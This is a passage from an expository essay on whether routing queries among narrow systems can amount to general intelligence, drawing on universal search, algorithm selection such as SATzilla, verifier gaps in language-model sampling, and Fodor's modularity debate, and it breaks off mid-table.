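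Ashby did not think this made intelligent machines impossible. A gardener who chooses a sieve doesn't have to pick the stones out of the soil by hand. Similarly, the designer of a router doesn't have to know the right choice for every query, only how to make something that will find it. Ashby therefore disagrees with Dembski about the prospects for intelligent machines, although both identify intelligence with choosing.

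### Finding the part that does the work

When a router uses a library of narrow systems to answer a question, it isn't always obvious which of the two is responsible for the answer. A dispute about waterfalls suggests a way to tell.

Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall can be said to compute anything. Water goes over the edge in one of a huge number of possible states and arrives at the bottom in another. If we label the states at the top as chess positions and the states at the bottom as moves, we can choose the labels so that the waterfall always turns a position into a good move. They concluded that a computation has only the meaning that an observer gives it.

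Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, replies by asking how anyone would use the waterfall to play chess. The program that translated between chess positions and states of the water would almost certainly have to find the good moves itself. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that uses about the same time and memory.

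Under the conjecture, we can test how much any component contributes by removing it and seeing how much the rest of the system has to grow to perform as well as before. In the yes-or-no library, the router needs only two more lines of code to print "yes" or "no" itself. The two systems therefore contribute as little as the waterfall does to playing chess, and the router does all the work of finding the answer.

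Suppose a library consists of a calculator and a dictionary, and a router sends anything containing digits to the calculator. Without the library, the router couldn't multiply or define words unless its designer added rules of arithmetic and tens of thousands of definitions, so nearly all of the system's ability comes from the library. But its coverage is poor, because most questions are neither sums nor requests for a definition.

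The prescription falls between these cases. Without the database, the controller would have to contain thousands of facts about drugs. A patient who couldn't read Portuguese would have no way to find the right fact in the database without the controller. Removing a part shows that the others depend on it, and the difficulty of replacing it gives a rough idea of how much it contributed. A programmer can replace the calculator in an afternoon. Replacing the drug database would take far longer, but the work is well understood. Nobody knows how to write a controller that could take any query a person might send and notice what was missing, such as an illness.

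### When no system has the answer

The reduction from question answering to routing requires full coverage, which a real library may not have. Suppose that out of 1,000 queries the calculator can answer 100, the translator 200 and the database 300, with no overlap. Coverage is 60%, and a perfect router answers 600 queries. No router that only selects among these systems can do better, so the engineer needs a new system to answer the other 400.

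The accuracy of the combined system depends on both coverage and how often the router picks a correct system. If coverage is 60%, and the router picks a correct system for 90% of the queries that have one, the combined system answers 54% of all queries correctly. *FlexRouter* (2026) describes a method that chooses a small set of models for each query and counts a success if at least one of them is right. It warns that this success rate isn't the accuracy a user would get, because a person or another system still has to pick the right answer from the set.

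Low coverage weakens the argument, because a router over a poor library might be easy to build. Sorting 1,000 queries into sums, translations and questions about drugs takes some skill, but not general intelligence. However, the router must then also recognise queries that no system in the library can answer. For example, Dembski's altered game of chess uses the same board and pieces as ordinary chess, so a router that goes by appearances will send it to the chess program.

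This is a particular problem for a universal router, since people can pose queries that didn't exist when engineers built the library. A narrow system covers a domain that somebody foresaw. To cover unfamiliar queries, the engineers must either rely on the controller to combine the old systems in new ways or add a system that can learn new domains, which is hardly narrow. Full coverage is easy to get from systems that know nothing, such as one that always answers "yes" and another that always answers "no", or from random sequences. It is much harder to get from systems that are each competent at only one thing, and Descartes may have been right to doubt that it can be done.

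### Libraries that already contain the difficulty

The argument also assumes that the library is cheap, and there are two ways for an expensive library to pass as a cheap one.

One is for a supposedly narrow system to be general. If S₇ can answer any question a person can, then a router that returns 7 for every query is perfect and trivial to write. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because N now includes the work of building S₇. But calling the whole "a router over specialised systems" would be misleading. The translation systems that engineers made by fine-tuning general language models could be an example, since they may have kept much of what the original model could do. Jitkrittum and colleagues route among models that are all fairly general to begin with. They claim only that their router reduces the cost of using that generality, not that it creates any.

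The other way is for the library to be enormous. If queries of up to 100 characters use only 26 letters and a space, and the shorter ones are padded with spaces, there are 27¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10¹⁴³. Each query could have its own system that only prints one fixed reply. These systems are each as simple as "yes" or "no". The router is trivial too, because it only has to look up the system labeled with the query. Coverage is complete if all the replies are good.

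A table that answers any short question is hard to build, even though each part is easy. Someone would have to write about 10¹⁴³ good replies, and N is the total work of writing them, so the table is not a counterexample to the contrapositive. It would also be impossible to store, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and each extra character in the query would make the table 27 times larger.

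Aaronson describes a similar table for conversations, with an entry for every possible history and the reply that a particular person would give next. He limits the exchange to a generous 10²⁰ bits, which makes the table finite. A computer could therefore pass the Turing test in principle, and anyone who says it can't has to argue from limits on time and memory. Some philosophers further conclude that a program which converses as well as the table but fits inside a real machine must contain something like concepts and an ability to reason, because nothing else would explain its small size. Aaronson finds this argument interesting but doesn't commit to it.

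Real libraries are nowhere near this size, but part of the work behind them is just as easy to overlook. Each dose in a drug database rests on clinical trials that the engineer who connects the database to a router didn't have to run. Suppose an existing library with full coverage is free for anyone to use. Building a router and connecting it to the library would then produce a human-level answerer, so the least work needed to build such an answerer can't be more than that. Apart from the connecting code, the router is therefore still as hard to build as general intelligence. But general intelligence itself may have become much easier to build, because other people have already done so much of the work.

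## When is choosing a solver easier than solving the problem?

A universal router is hard to build because people can send it any query, but most routers have an easier task. Choosing a solver can be much easier than solving the problem when a quick test exposes wrong answers, when the solvers are all correct and differ only in speed, when surface features of the query show which solver it needs, or when a wrong choice does little harm.

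### When answers are cheap to check

Suppose a library has ten systems, and someone asks for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. Each system takes one second to propose a pair, and a verifier takes 0.1 seconds to multiply the pair. The router doesn't need to know any number theory. It runs the systems in turn and keeps the first answer that passes:

R(x) = the first i for which V(x, Sᵢ(x)) = 1,

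where V is the verifier and 1 means "pass". The pair 83 and 97 passes, whichever system proposed it.

In the worst case, this takes 10 × (1 + 0.1) = 11 seconds. If exactly one system is right and the order is random, the router makes 5.5 tries on average, which takes about 6 seconds. With ten computers working at once, the search takes 1.1 seconds. A perfect router would still wait one second for the system it chose, so it would save at most ten seconds.

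The cost grows with the size of the library. A thousand systems would take up to 18 minutes on one computer.

### A router over all programs

In the early 1970s Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook, extended this method to a library of every possible program. His universal search runs them all side by side, checks whatever they print, and stops at the first answer that passes. A program ℓ bits long gets a 2^−ℓ share of the computer's time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. The shares add up to no more than 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another.

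The slowdown follows directly. Suppose p would take time t to produce a correct answer and have it checked, if it had the computer to itself. After the search has run for a total time T, p has received 2^−ℓ × T. It finishes when this equals t, so

T = 2^ℓ × t.

The search never takes longer than this, and it may stop earlier if another program succeeds first. For a 30-bit program, the factor is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, so a program that takes one second on its own may take 34 years in the search. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text. For a program of 1,000 characters, the factor has over 2,400 digits.

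The factor depends on the program, not the question, so the search is as fast as the best program for the problem, up to a constant factor, even if nobody has discovered that program yet. Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that his teacher Andrey Kolmogorov was not impressed by this kind of optimality, which he found too abstract. Kolmogorov cared more about Levin's remark that all search problems reduce to one. Levin published both results in the same paper.

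Universal search also limits the argument that a router must be hard to build if its library is easy to build. Its library takes no effort to build, and its router takes perhaps a page of code. If someone had a fast verifier for every question people can answer, and if some program could answer them all, this page of code would answer them at a human level. It would be far too slow to use, because it has no built-in information about which programs suit which problems and has to spend time searching instead. The argument about building effort therefore applies only to answerers that are fast enough to use.

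Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, calculate how much time such insight is worth. They show that the largest speed-up a universal solver can get from past data is given by

log(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where I(h : D) is the information that the data D and the solution h have in common. Counted in bits, each bit of relevant experience halves the search. If experience supplies 20 of the 30 bits in the example, the factor falls from about a billion to 1,024, and the wait from 34 years to 17 minutes. Without a penalty for time, they add, a system can solve everything by brute force and learn nothing. They call such systems savants. Their results cover only tasks that come with a checker, a restriction they admit is narrow.

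Levin suspects, though he offers this only as a feeling, that the constant factors need not be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. Each bit wasted by the language that describes the programs doubles the search time, and it is not known whether a nearly perfect search algorithm exists. *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (Trevisan, 2010) studies whether the exponential dependence on program length can be made polynomial.

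### Checking the program instead of the answer

Universal search has to check every answer, which is a problem if checking is slow. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids this by looking for proofs about programs. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that is known to be correct, and runs three processes at once:

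- One process, with 10% of the computer's time, lists all possible proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same answers as the specification and finishes within a time t_p(x) on input x.
- Another 10% goes to computing these time limits for the input at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes to running whichever program has the lowest time limit so far.

Hutter proves that the total time is at most

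5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

for every program p that has such a proof. The multiplier on the running time is now only 5, whatever the length of the program. But the search for proofs has to go somewhere, and it goes into the constants c_p and d_p. The constant c_p doubles with every bit in the proof. If the proof has 100 characters of 8 bits each, c_p is about 5 × 10²⁴², before a further factor that grows with the square of the proof's length. Since c_p doesn't depend on x, the theory treats it as negligible for large enough inputs, but no input that a person will ever type is large enough.

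Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous" and compares them with those in matrix multiplication. One method multiplies two n × n matrices in a number of steps proportional to n^2.81, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method, but programmers don't use it because its large constant makes it slower on any matrix they meet in practice.

He also says his theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. The request about the Portuguese prescription is one of these, and the proof search couldn't supply the missing specification.

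### When every solver is correct

Even without a quick way to check answers, a router can be simple if all its systems give correct ones. For example, insertion sort orders a nearly sorted list very quickly but is slow on a shuffled one. A router that chooses it for a shuffled list wastes some time but still returns the right list.

*The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975) named the general task of choosing a solver. In Rice's model, a selector measures some features of the input, uses them to predict how well each algorithm will perform, and picks the one with the best prediction. A router that picks the system most likely to be correct works the same way, except that Rice's selector may predict speed instead of correctness.

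The best-known selector is SATzilla, described in detail by Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011). It chooses solvers for satisfiability (SAT), the logic problem that Cook proved NP-complete. The task is to determine whether a formula such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)" can be made true by setting each letter to true or false. With 300 letters, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings. Good solvers avoid trying most of them, but a solver that finishes one formula in milliseconds may need weeks for another of the same size. Different solvers are slow on different formulas.

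The 2007 version of SATzilla had seven solvers to choose from. For a mixed collection of formulas, it worked as follows:

1. It ran one solver for 5 seconds and a different kind of solver for 2 seconds, in case the formula was easy. The 5-second run alone solved 43% of the formulas.
2. It computed 48 features of the formula, within a limit of 60 seconds. If that took too long, it went straight to a backup solver.
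3. It used the features to predict how long each solver would take.
4. It ran the solver with the shortest predicted time, and if that one crashed, the next best.

Some of the features are simple, such as the number of letters, the number of clauses and the ratio between them. Others describe how the clauses share letters, or how evenly each letter appears with and without "not". The slowest to compute come from running a solver for about a second and recording its progress. Xu and colleagues made the predictions with a standard statistical regression fitted to the solvers' past running times.

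None of this requires solving the formula, but people who knew the problem well chose the features. Xu and colleagues say that this choice can't in general be automated and has to reflect a domain expert's knowledge.

SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, which had more than 30 entrants. In Xu and colleagues' own tests on the mixed collection, it averaged 159 seconds per formula, compared with 389 for the best single solver. On formulas from industry, SATzilla was only 23% faster than the best single solver, and the features took too long to compute for 15.5% of the formulas. These averages exclude the formulas that none of the seven solvers could finish within 20 minutes, which were about a third of the original collection. A selector can't help with those because it can only choose among the seven solvers.

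SATzilla also estimates whether the formula is satisfiable, which is the question the solvers answer. On the mixed collection, it was right 78% of the time. If its library contained only one system that always prints "yes" and another that always prints "no", SATzilla would get 22% of the formulas wrong. With real solvers, a wrong guess only makes its predictions of their running times less accurate, so a poor guess at the answer can still be a good basis for choosing a solver.

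### Selection since SATzilla

Researchers usually compare a selector with one that always uses the solver with the best average performance, and with an imaginary one that always makes the best choice. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a survey, says that selection brings large gains when the solvers have different strengths and the problem features are informative and quick to compute.

Recent selectors often learn their own features from the structure of the input. *Instance-Aware Algorithm Selection for Maximum Clique via a Dual-Channel Graph Neural Architecture* (2025) describes a selector for finding the largest group in a network whose members are all connected. The best single solver took 201 seconds on average, and the selector was 8.27 times faster. On networks with a clear community structure, the selector cut the share of runs that hit the time limit from 29% to 5%. It fell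 short of the ideal selector on the two hardest families of networks.

For SAT, *GraphBench* (2025) reports that neural networks that read the formula as a graph chose solvers better than selectors that used SATzilla's features. Only one of the feature-based selectors improved on always using the best single solver. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) tries to avoid the need for expert knowledge by converting the input to numbers with a general text-embedding method.

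These selectors all learn from examples. In *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, Gupta and Roughgarden (2015) identify conditions that guarantee such learning works well. Their guarantees apply to one application at a time and require new inputs to resemble the examples, whereas a universal router's inputs are not limited in this way.

### What undecidability rules out

*Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, a 2012 survey, reports that algorithm selection is undecidable in general, meaning no program can do it correctly in every case. Whether this is true depends on what the selector has to do.

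No selector can read any two programs and an input and always choose a program that finishes when at least one of them would. If such a selector existed, someone could write two programs, A and B, that both run it to see which of them it chooses. Each would run forever if chosen and stop if not, so the selector would always choose the one that runs forever. Turing's proof that no program can tell whether any given program will stop uses the same trick.

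With a time limit, selection is decidable, because the selector can run both programs up to the limit and see which finishes first. The SAT Competition has a time limit, so undecidability is no obstacle to SATzilla.

The practical difficulty is choosing a solver without running them all. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) points out that when the aim is to save time, a single completed trial already solves the problem, so a selector has to rely on what it learned beforehand. The simplest alternative is to run all the solvers in parallel, but they then compete for the same hardware. *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?* compares the two approaches on solvers from the 2018 SAT Competition and finds that selection is better once many solvers would have to run at once.

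### When the surface shows the domain

Some queries carry a label that identifies their type. Every PNG image begins with the same eight bytes, and a PDF normally begins with "%PDF", so a computer can choose the right program to open either file without knowing what the picture shows or what the document is about.

Languages are almost as easy to tell apart. Greek has its own alphabet, and a text with "não" and "ção" in it is probably Portuguese. A program that counts short sequences of letters can identify the language of a paragraph very reliably, though it can't translate a word. Single words are harder. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, so a program can't tell which language it is from the word alone.

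Routing is easy in these cases because one feature that is easy to detect determines which system will be correct. Once the router knows that the text is Portuguese, reading it more closely wouldn't change the choice of translation program. People deliberately made files easy to route by agreeing on a label and writing programs that add it. With a telephone menu where callers press 1 for a lost card, the callers do the routing themselves.

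The surface features of a request show much less about what the user wants done than about its language or file format. The letters on the ciclosporin prescription show that it is in Portuguese, but not that the question leaves out the illness. A PDF label doesn't show whether the user wants the document summarised, translated or checked for contradictions.

### When mistakes are cheap

A router can also be simple if it doesn't have to be very good. Suppose a bank's router sends 5% of 1,000 daily messages to the wrong department, and an employee takes a minute to forward each one. Correcting the mistakes takes 50 minutes a day, and a more intelligent router might cost more than it saved.

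A router's error rate doesn't show how much damage its errors do. *Probe-Based Routing for Join Optimizer Selection* (2026) deals with databases, where a program has to choose the order in which to combine tables. It notes that one slow choice can take up a large share of the total time even if most choices are right. For example, if 99 queries take one second each and a bad choice makes the hundredth take 200 seconds, that query takes up two thirds of the time. The paper's router therefore falls back on the standard rule of PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. A fallback limits the damage, but it needs a default that is acceptable for every query.

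When a bank's router sends a question about mortgages to the lost-card department, an employee there notices the mistake and usually knows where the question belongs. The arrangement works partly because a person with general intelligence handles the messages that the router gets wrong. But a patient who receives the transplant dose of ciclosporin for psoriasis may have no way of noticing the mistake.

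### Why open questions are harder

Suppose someone asks for an essay on whether Britain should have joined the euro. A program can quickly check the length and spelling, but judging the argument requires knowing some economics and history, following the reasoning, and noticing what the essay leaves out. Someone who can do all this could probably write a decent essay too.

Checking a diagnosis or a plan can take much of the work of making one. To check that a fever comes from an infection, a doctor has to consider what else could cause it, which is most of the work of diagnosis. The patient's recovery may show weeks later whether the diagnosis was right, but a router has to choose a solver before then. To check a plan for evacuating a hospital in a flood, someone has to foresee which roads will flood and which patients can't be moved.

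Checking can still take less work than producing. Most people can tell that a soup is too salty even if they can't cook. Katz needed only a few months to find the gap in a proof that had taken Wiles about seven years, but checking it required much the same expertise as writing it. A simple program can check a proof in seconds if it is written in a fully formal language, but somebody has to translate it into that language first.

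The other conditions don't hold either. The available systems differ in how good their essays are, not just in how fast they write them. The wording of a question often reveals its subject but not what a good answer needs. A persuasive essay with a false premise, or a plausible diagnosis of the wrong disease, can do harm because the reader doesn't notice the error.

A router that tried every solver would need a verifier for every subject people ask about. For open questions, such a verifier would itself be close to a general intelligence, so the difficulty would move from the router to the verifier.

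### Finding the right answer among many

Researchers can measure this difficulty by asking one language model the same question many times. Its answers vary, so they form a kind of library with its own coverage. A selection method then has to find a correct answer if the library contains one.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on problems from real software projects, using automated tests to decide whether a repair worked. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Because the tests could pick out a working repair, one success among the 250 attempts was enough to solve a problem. METR's finding about rejected code changes suggests, though, that maintainers would still reject some repairs that pass the tests.

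Without such tests, a system sometimes produces a correct answer but fails to pick it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines this loss as coverage minus the share of questions for which the system picks a correct answer. In *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), which tests models on writing research code, GPT-4o scored 35.3% with one attempt and 48.2% when a perfect verifier chose the best of five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 31.8% to 42.2%. When the models judged their own attempts, they scored somewhat higher than with a single attempt but well below what they reached with the perfect verifier. Both models are old, and newer ones may judge better.

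*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares several ways of choosing from the same answers. A small model answered 512 school mathematics problems 32 times each, and at least one answer was correct for 77.2% of the problems.

| How the answer is chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 20.9% |
| A verifier that checks only the format | 21.3% |
| The most common answer | 45.5% |
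| A perfect verifier | 77.2% |

Choosing the most common answer needs no verifier and more than doubles the score, but it still misses a correct answer for nearly a third of all the problems. It also works only because the answers are numbers, which can match exactly. Thirty-two essays on the euro would all be different, so none would be the most common. The format check, like marking an essay on its length and spelling, measures something real, but it was almost no help in finding correct answers.

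Most verifiers are somewhere between these and a perfect one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a verifier that accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Let p be the chance that any one answer is correct. If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, and the verdicts are independent, its chance of success with N answers is

(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = τp + f(1 − p).

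Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts any given answer. The first factor is the chance that an accepted answer is correct, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N answers. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, but the first doesn't change.

Suppose the model is right 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. With 32 answers, coverage (the chance that at least one is correct) is 81%, but the system succeeds only 32% of the time. With unlimited answers, coverage approaches 100% but success stays at 32%, because wrong answers are so common that they make up 68% of those the verifier accepts. To reach 90% success, the system would need a verifier that accepts only about one in 190 wrong answers. On a harder question, where the model is right 1% of the time, the system would succeed at most 8% of the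 time with the original verifier.

Checking the same answers again helps less than it seems to, because the verdicts aren't independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool that judge again, and other judges too.

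## Can narrow systems claim their own queries, so that no router is needed?

An engineer who can't build a universal router might instead have each narrow system read every query and claim only those it can answer, so that no component has to choose between systems. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about a version of this idea, because some of them think the human mind is a collection of narrow systems.

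### Triangles, squares and potato futures

Psychologists call such a system a module. The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularized the term in 1983 with a list of nine typical features. The most important, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), is that a module can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind. In one illusion, for example, two lines of equal length still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but reasoning wasn't. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the idea to reasoning, and the view that most or all of the mind consists of modules is called massive modularity.

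Fodor attacked this view in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) with an argument he called the input problem. Clarke, in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, sets it out in detail. Suppose a mind contains only two modules, M1 for thinking about triangles and M2 for thinking about squares. M1 turns on only when it meets a representation with the property P1, and M2 only when it meets one with the property P2. Something must give each representation its property before either module can respond, and Fodor sees two options:

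- A single mechanism receives all representations and marks some P1 and others P2. It handles both shapes, so it is less specialised than either module, and the mind isn't modular throughout.
- One mechanism assigns P1 and another assigns P2. Something must then decide which representations go to which mechanism, perhaps by attaching a label such as GOTO-BOX-2. Whatever attaches the labels faces the same two options, and so on without end.

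The regress would stop if the senses did the sorting, since nothing has to sort light before it reaches the eye. Fodor considers this implausible for most of what people think about. His example is the cheater-detection module that Cosmides and Tooby proposed, which determines whether someone has taken a benefit without giving what they owe in return. It should turn on only during a social exchange, such as a sale or a returned favour, so something must first recognise that an exchange is going on. The cues are subtle, since a neighbour who waters someone's plants may be doing a kindness or returning a favour from last summer, and both look the same. Fodor doubts that a module with access to only a little information could reliably recognise an exchange.

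He makes a similar argument about rules of thumb, which Pinker quotes in *So How Does the Mind Work?*. Someone who is unsure whether to invest in potato futures could do what Jones advises. But how much to trust Jones depends on who Jones is and what the advice is about, so choosing the method may take as much knowledge as solving the problem. This is very close to the claim that a universal router is as hard to build as general intelligence.

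Pinker replies that Fodor assumes people choose their methods reliably. In practice, Pinker says, people invest because everyone else is investing, or because of a brother-in-law, a confident stranger on the telephone or a glossy brochure. Crude cues can explain choices this poor. That is a good defence of modules as a theory of how people think, but it is less help to an engineer, who wants a system that chooses better than these investors do.

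### Modules that all meet the same inputs

The anthropologist Clark Barrett questioned the assumption that inputs have to be sent to the right module. His *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (2005) compares modules to enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. Thousands of kinds of molecule drift in the same fluid, and nothing sorts them. Each enzyme has a site that only certain molecules fit. When one of these molecules arrives, the enzyme changes it and releases the result, which another enzyme may then pick up. Enzymes can also attach chemical tags that change how other enzymes treat a molecule.

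In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban give a simpler example. Light and sound reach both the eyes and the ears, but eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound, so no routing device is needed. They conclude that any device sensitive to only one kind of input can select its own inputs.

This answers the argument about triangles and squares. M1 could receive every shape and respond only to those with three corners, while M2 responded only to those with four. Fodor's first option isn't much of a problem for an engineer either. A mechanism that marks both kinds of shape accepts a wider range of inputs than M1 or M2, but it only has to count corners, so it is less specialised without being more intelligent. The same is true of a program that reads the first few bytes of a file to find out whether it is a picture.

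Wilson, in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, also argues that the input problem shows at most that modules can't all be equally modular. The problem implies that each module gets its inputs from a less specialised one, which would make the systems nearest the senses the least specialised of all. But everyone, including Fodor, considers those systems the clearest examples of modules. Wilson thinks Fodor overlooked that a mechanism that accepts only a narrow range of inputs may still produce many different outputs, so a few specialised mechanisms can feed many others.

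Whether a module could recognise a social exchange is a harder question. Pinker points out that psychologists have had an idea of how it might work since 1944, when Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of simple moving shapes, and viewers automatically saw them as characters trying to help or hurt each other. Pinker suggests that a system that infers people's goals from their behaviour could feed the one that recognises exchanges, which could feed the cheater detector. The modules would then form a network in which no single part sorts everything.

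Experiments on reasoning show how much information such a network has to detect. Barrett and Kurzban describe one in which people had to check whether anyone had broken the rule "If you have worked for 15 years then you receive a pension". People told to think as workers tended to look for employers who withheld pensions, while those told to think as employers tended to look for employees with pensions they hadn't earned. The wording was the same in both cases, so a module that responded only to the wording couldn't have produced this difference. Barrett and Kurzban don't see this as a problem, because they define a module by what it specialises in and allow it to use information from many sources. They compare it to a web search engine, which is a specialised device with access to the whole internet.

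With this looser definition, much of the disagreement disappears. Clarke argues that Cosmides and Tooby never claimed that the whole mind was modular, and he accepts that everything must come together somewhere, to some degree. Pinker says that nobody ever held the view Fodor attacked. The looser definition saves the theory, but if a module can draw on anything the mind knows to recognise its inputs, the difficult part is now inside the module, and a module is no longer something easy to build.

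### The cost of letting everyone look

Another problem is that every module has to examine every input. In *Modularity and relevance*, Sperber (2005), who thinks the mind is entirely modular, concedes that there would be a "computational explosion" if each module fully processed everything that met its conditions. He proposes that modules compete for a limited supply of energy. For example, Sperber would recognise his Paris dentist at once in the dentist's usual surroundings. But if the dentist sat in the second row at a lecture Sperber was giving in London, Sperber thinks it could take him most of the lecture to notice, because he wouldn't expect to see him there.

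In the earlier paper *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, Sperber suggests that no higher process needs to distribute the energy, because it goes to whatever stands out most. Suppose he wakes up and sees a wet street. He normally concludes that it has rained, but the city washes the street on the first of each month. If today is the first, the date and the wet street may together remind him of the washing, and he won't draw his usual conclusion. This works only when the relevant fact stands out. If a patient's ciclosporin dose depends on an illness that nobody has mentioned, the system has to notice that this information is missing.

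Tzu-Wei Hung argues in *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) that Barrett's model escapes the regress "only at a high cost". He also says that the model would have to respond to the meaning of representations as well as their form, and that it doesn't. Barrett and Kurzban would reject this requirement, because they think brains, like computers, respond only to form. The practical question is then how complicated the form is. Three corners are easy to detect, but nobody can write down the form that all repayments of favours share.

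In *On the input problem for massive modularity* (2005), the philosopher John Collins argues that Fodor has not shown massive modularity to be incoherent, but that how inputs reach the right process is a real empirical problem. He calls it "a problem for everyone", not only for believers in modules. A single general system would also have to work out whether a gift was a repayment, or recognize that a question about a dose depends on an illness. The difficulty is therefore a reason to doubt that splitting a general system into narrow ones would remove it, but not a reason to think a collection of narrow systems is impossible.

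### Demons that shout

Engineers had been building systems without a conventional router since long before this debate. In 1958 Oliver Selfridge, a computer scientist at MIT, described a design for recognising patterns that he called Pandemonium, because its parts were "demons" that shouted. It works in four stages:

1. Data demons store the input, such as the image of a letter.
2. Computational demons each look for one feature, such as a crossbar, and report how strongly it is present.
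3. Cognitive demons each stand for one possible answer. They multiply each feature's strength by a weight, add up the results and shout with that loudness.
4. A decision demon chooses the loudest.

In symbols, if fᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢⱼ is the weight that the demon for answer j gives it, the demon's loudness is

Lⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼfᵢ.

Suppose the features are a crossbar, two upright strokes and a point at the top. The demon for H gives them weights of 1, 2 and 0, and the demon for A gives them weights of 1, 0 and 2. An H has the crossbar and the upright strokes but no point, so H's demon shouts at loudness 3 and A's at loudness 1. The decision demon can pick H by comparing the two loudnesses, without any knowledge of letters.

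The knowledge is in the features and weights, and Selfridge wanted the program to learn both. It would adjust the weights after seeing examples with known answers, discard features that contributed little, and make new ones by altering or combining the rest. He applied the idea to telling dots from dashes in hand-sent Morse code, where operators' timing varies.

Pandemonium has no way to reject an input. If someone shows it the Greek letter Ω, one of the demons for Latin letters will still be the loudest, even if only slightly. A designer could set a minimum loudness, but an unfamiliar input may share enough features with a familiar one to exceed it. A Cyrillic Н, for example, looks exactly like a Latin H but stands for the sound "n".

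### Blackboards

Pandemonium's demons report only once, while the specialists in a blackboard system work on the same problem over many steps, reading from and writing to a shared memory. Allen Newell described the idea in 1962, comparing it to workers who all look at one blackboard and judge for themselves when they have something useful to add.

The best-known example is Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Its blackboard had several levels, from short segments of sound through syllables and words to phrases. Specialist programs called knowledge sources each had two parts, a condition that described when the source was relevant and an action that added or changed something on the blackboard. A typical sequence went like this:

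1. One source divided the sound into segments and wrote down possible labels for them.
2. The segments met the condition of another source, which proposed syllables, and these led a further source to propose words.
3. A source that knew the grammar looked for words that could follow each other, and predicted what might come next.
4. Other sources compared the predictions with the sound, and raised or lowered the ratings of the words.

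Hearsay-II correctly interpreted about 90% of test sentences with a vocabulary of around 1,000 words, all of them requests to search a collection of documents. No source needed information about which other sources existed. But the conditions for many actions were usually met at the same time, and carrying out all of them would have taken far too long. So although the sources claimed their own work, the program still needed a scheduler to act as a controller. The scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one first.

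Harpy, a rival program at the same university, used a single network instead of independent specialists. Its designers compiled what they knew about sounds, words and grammar into the network in advance, and the program searched for the best path through it. With the same vocabulary, it understood about 95% of sentences, so letting specialists volunteer brought no advantage in accuracy on this limited task. One comparison doesn't settle which design is better in general, and Harpy's approach depended on a grammar small enough to compile.

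### Bids for contracts

In 1980 Reid Smith published the contract net protocol, a set of rules for dividing work among computers that borrows from the way companies invite tenders:

1. A computer with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces it. The announcement describes the task briefly and states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. Each of the others checks whether it is eligible and compares the task with any others on offer.
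3. Those that want the task send bids describing what they could contribute.
4. The manager awards the contract to the best bidder or bidders.
5. The contractor does the work and reports back. It may divide the task and become a manager itself by announcing the parts.

Smith's main example was a network of sensors that tracked vehicles over a wide area. A manager might request sensors in a region, and each computer would bid with its position and a list of its equipment. These bids are reliable because a computer can easily store its own position and whether it has a microphone.

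In the ciclosporin example, a manager could announce "translate this Portuguese prescription", and the translation program would be right to bid. But the manager would already have divided the question into parts and determined that the translation had to come first. If it announced the whole question instead, it would get no suitable bids, because no program could answer it alone. The protocol allows a contractor to take on the whole question and subcontract the pieces, but that contractor would then be acting as the controller.

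Pandemonium, blackboards and contract nets all replace one large decision with many small ones about whether a given system suits a given input. The best possible router picks the system most likely to be correct, so if every system could accurately estimate its own chance of being correct, routing would only require picking the highest estimate. But the system that always prints "yes" is correct only when the answer is yes, so estimating its chance of being correct is the same task as answering the question.

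### Ninety-nine systems with a small fault

Even a low rate of mistaken claims causes trouble in a large library. Suppose that one system out of 100 can answer a query, and that it always claims the queries it can answer. Each of the other 99 wrongly claims a query 1% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.63.

In 63% of cases, then, the right system has at least one rival, although each system on its own is 99% reliable. The chance depends on the size of the library and the rate of false claims:

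| Unsuitable systems | 1% false claims | 0.1% false claims | 0.01% false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
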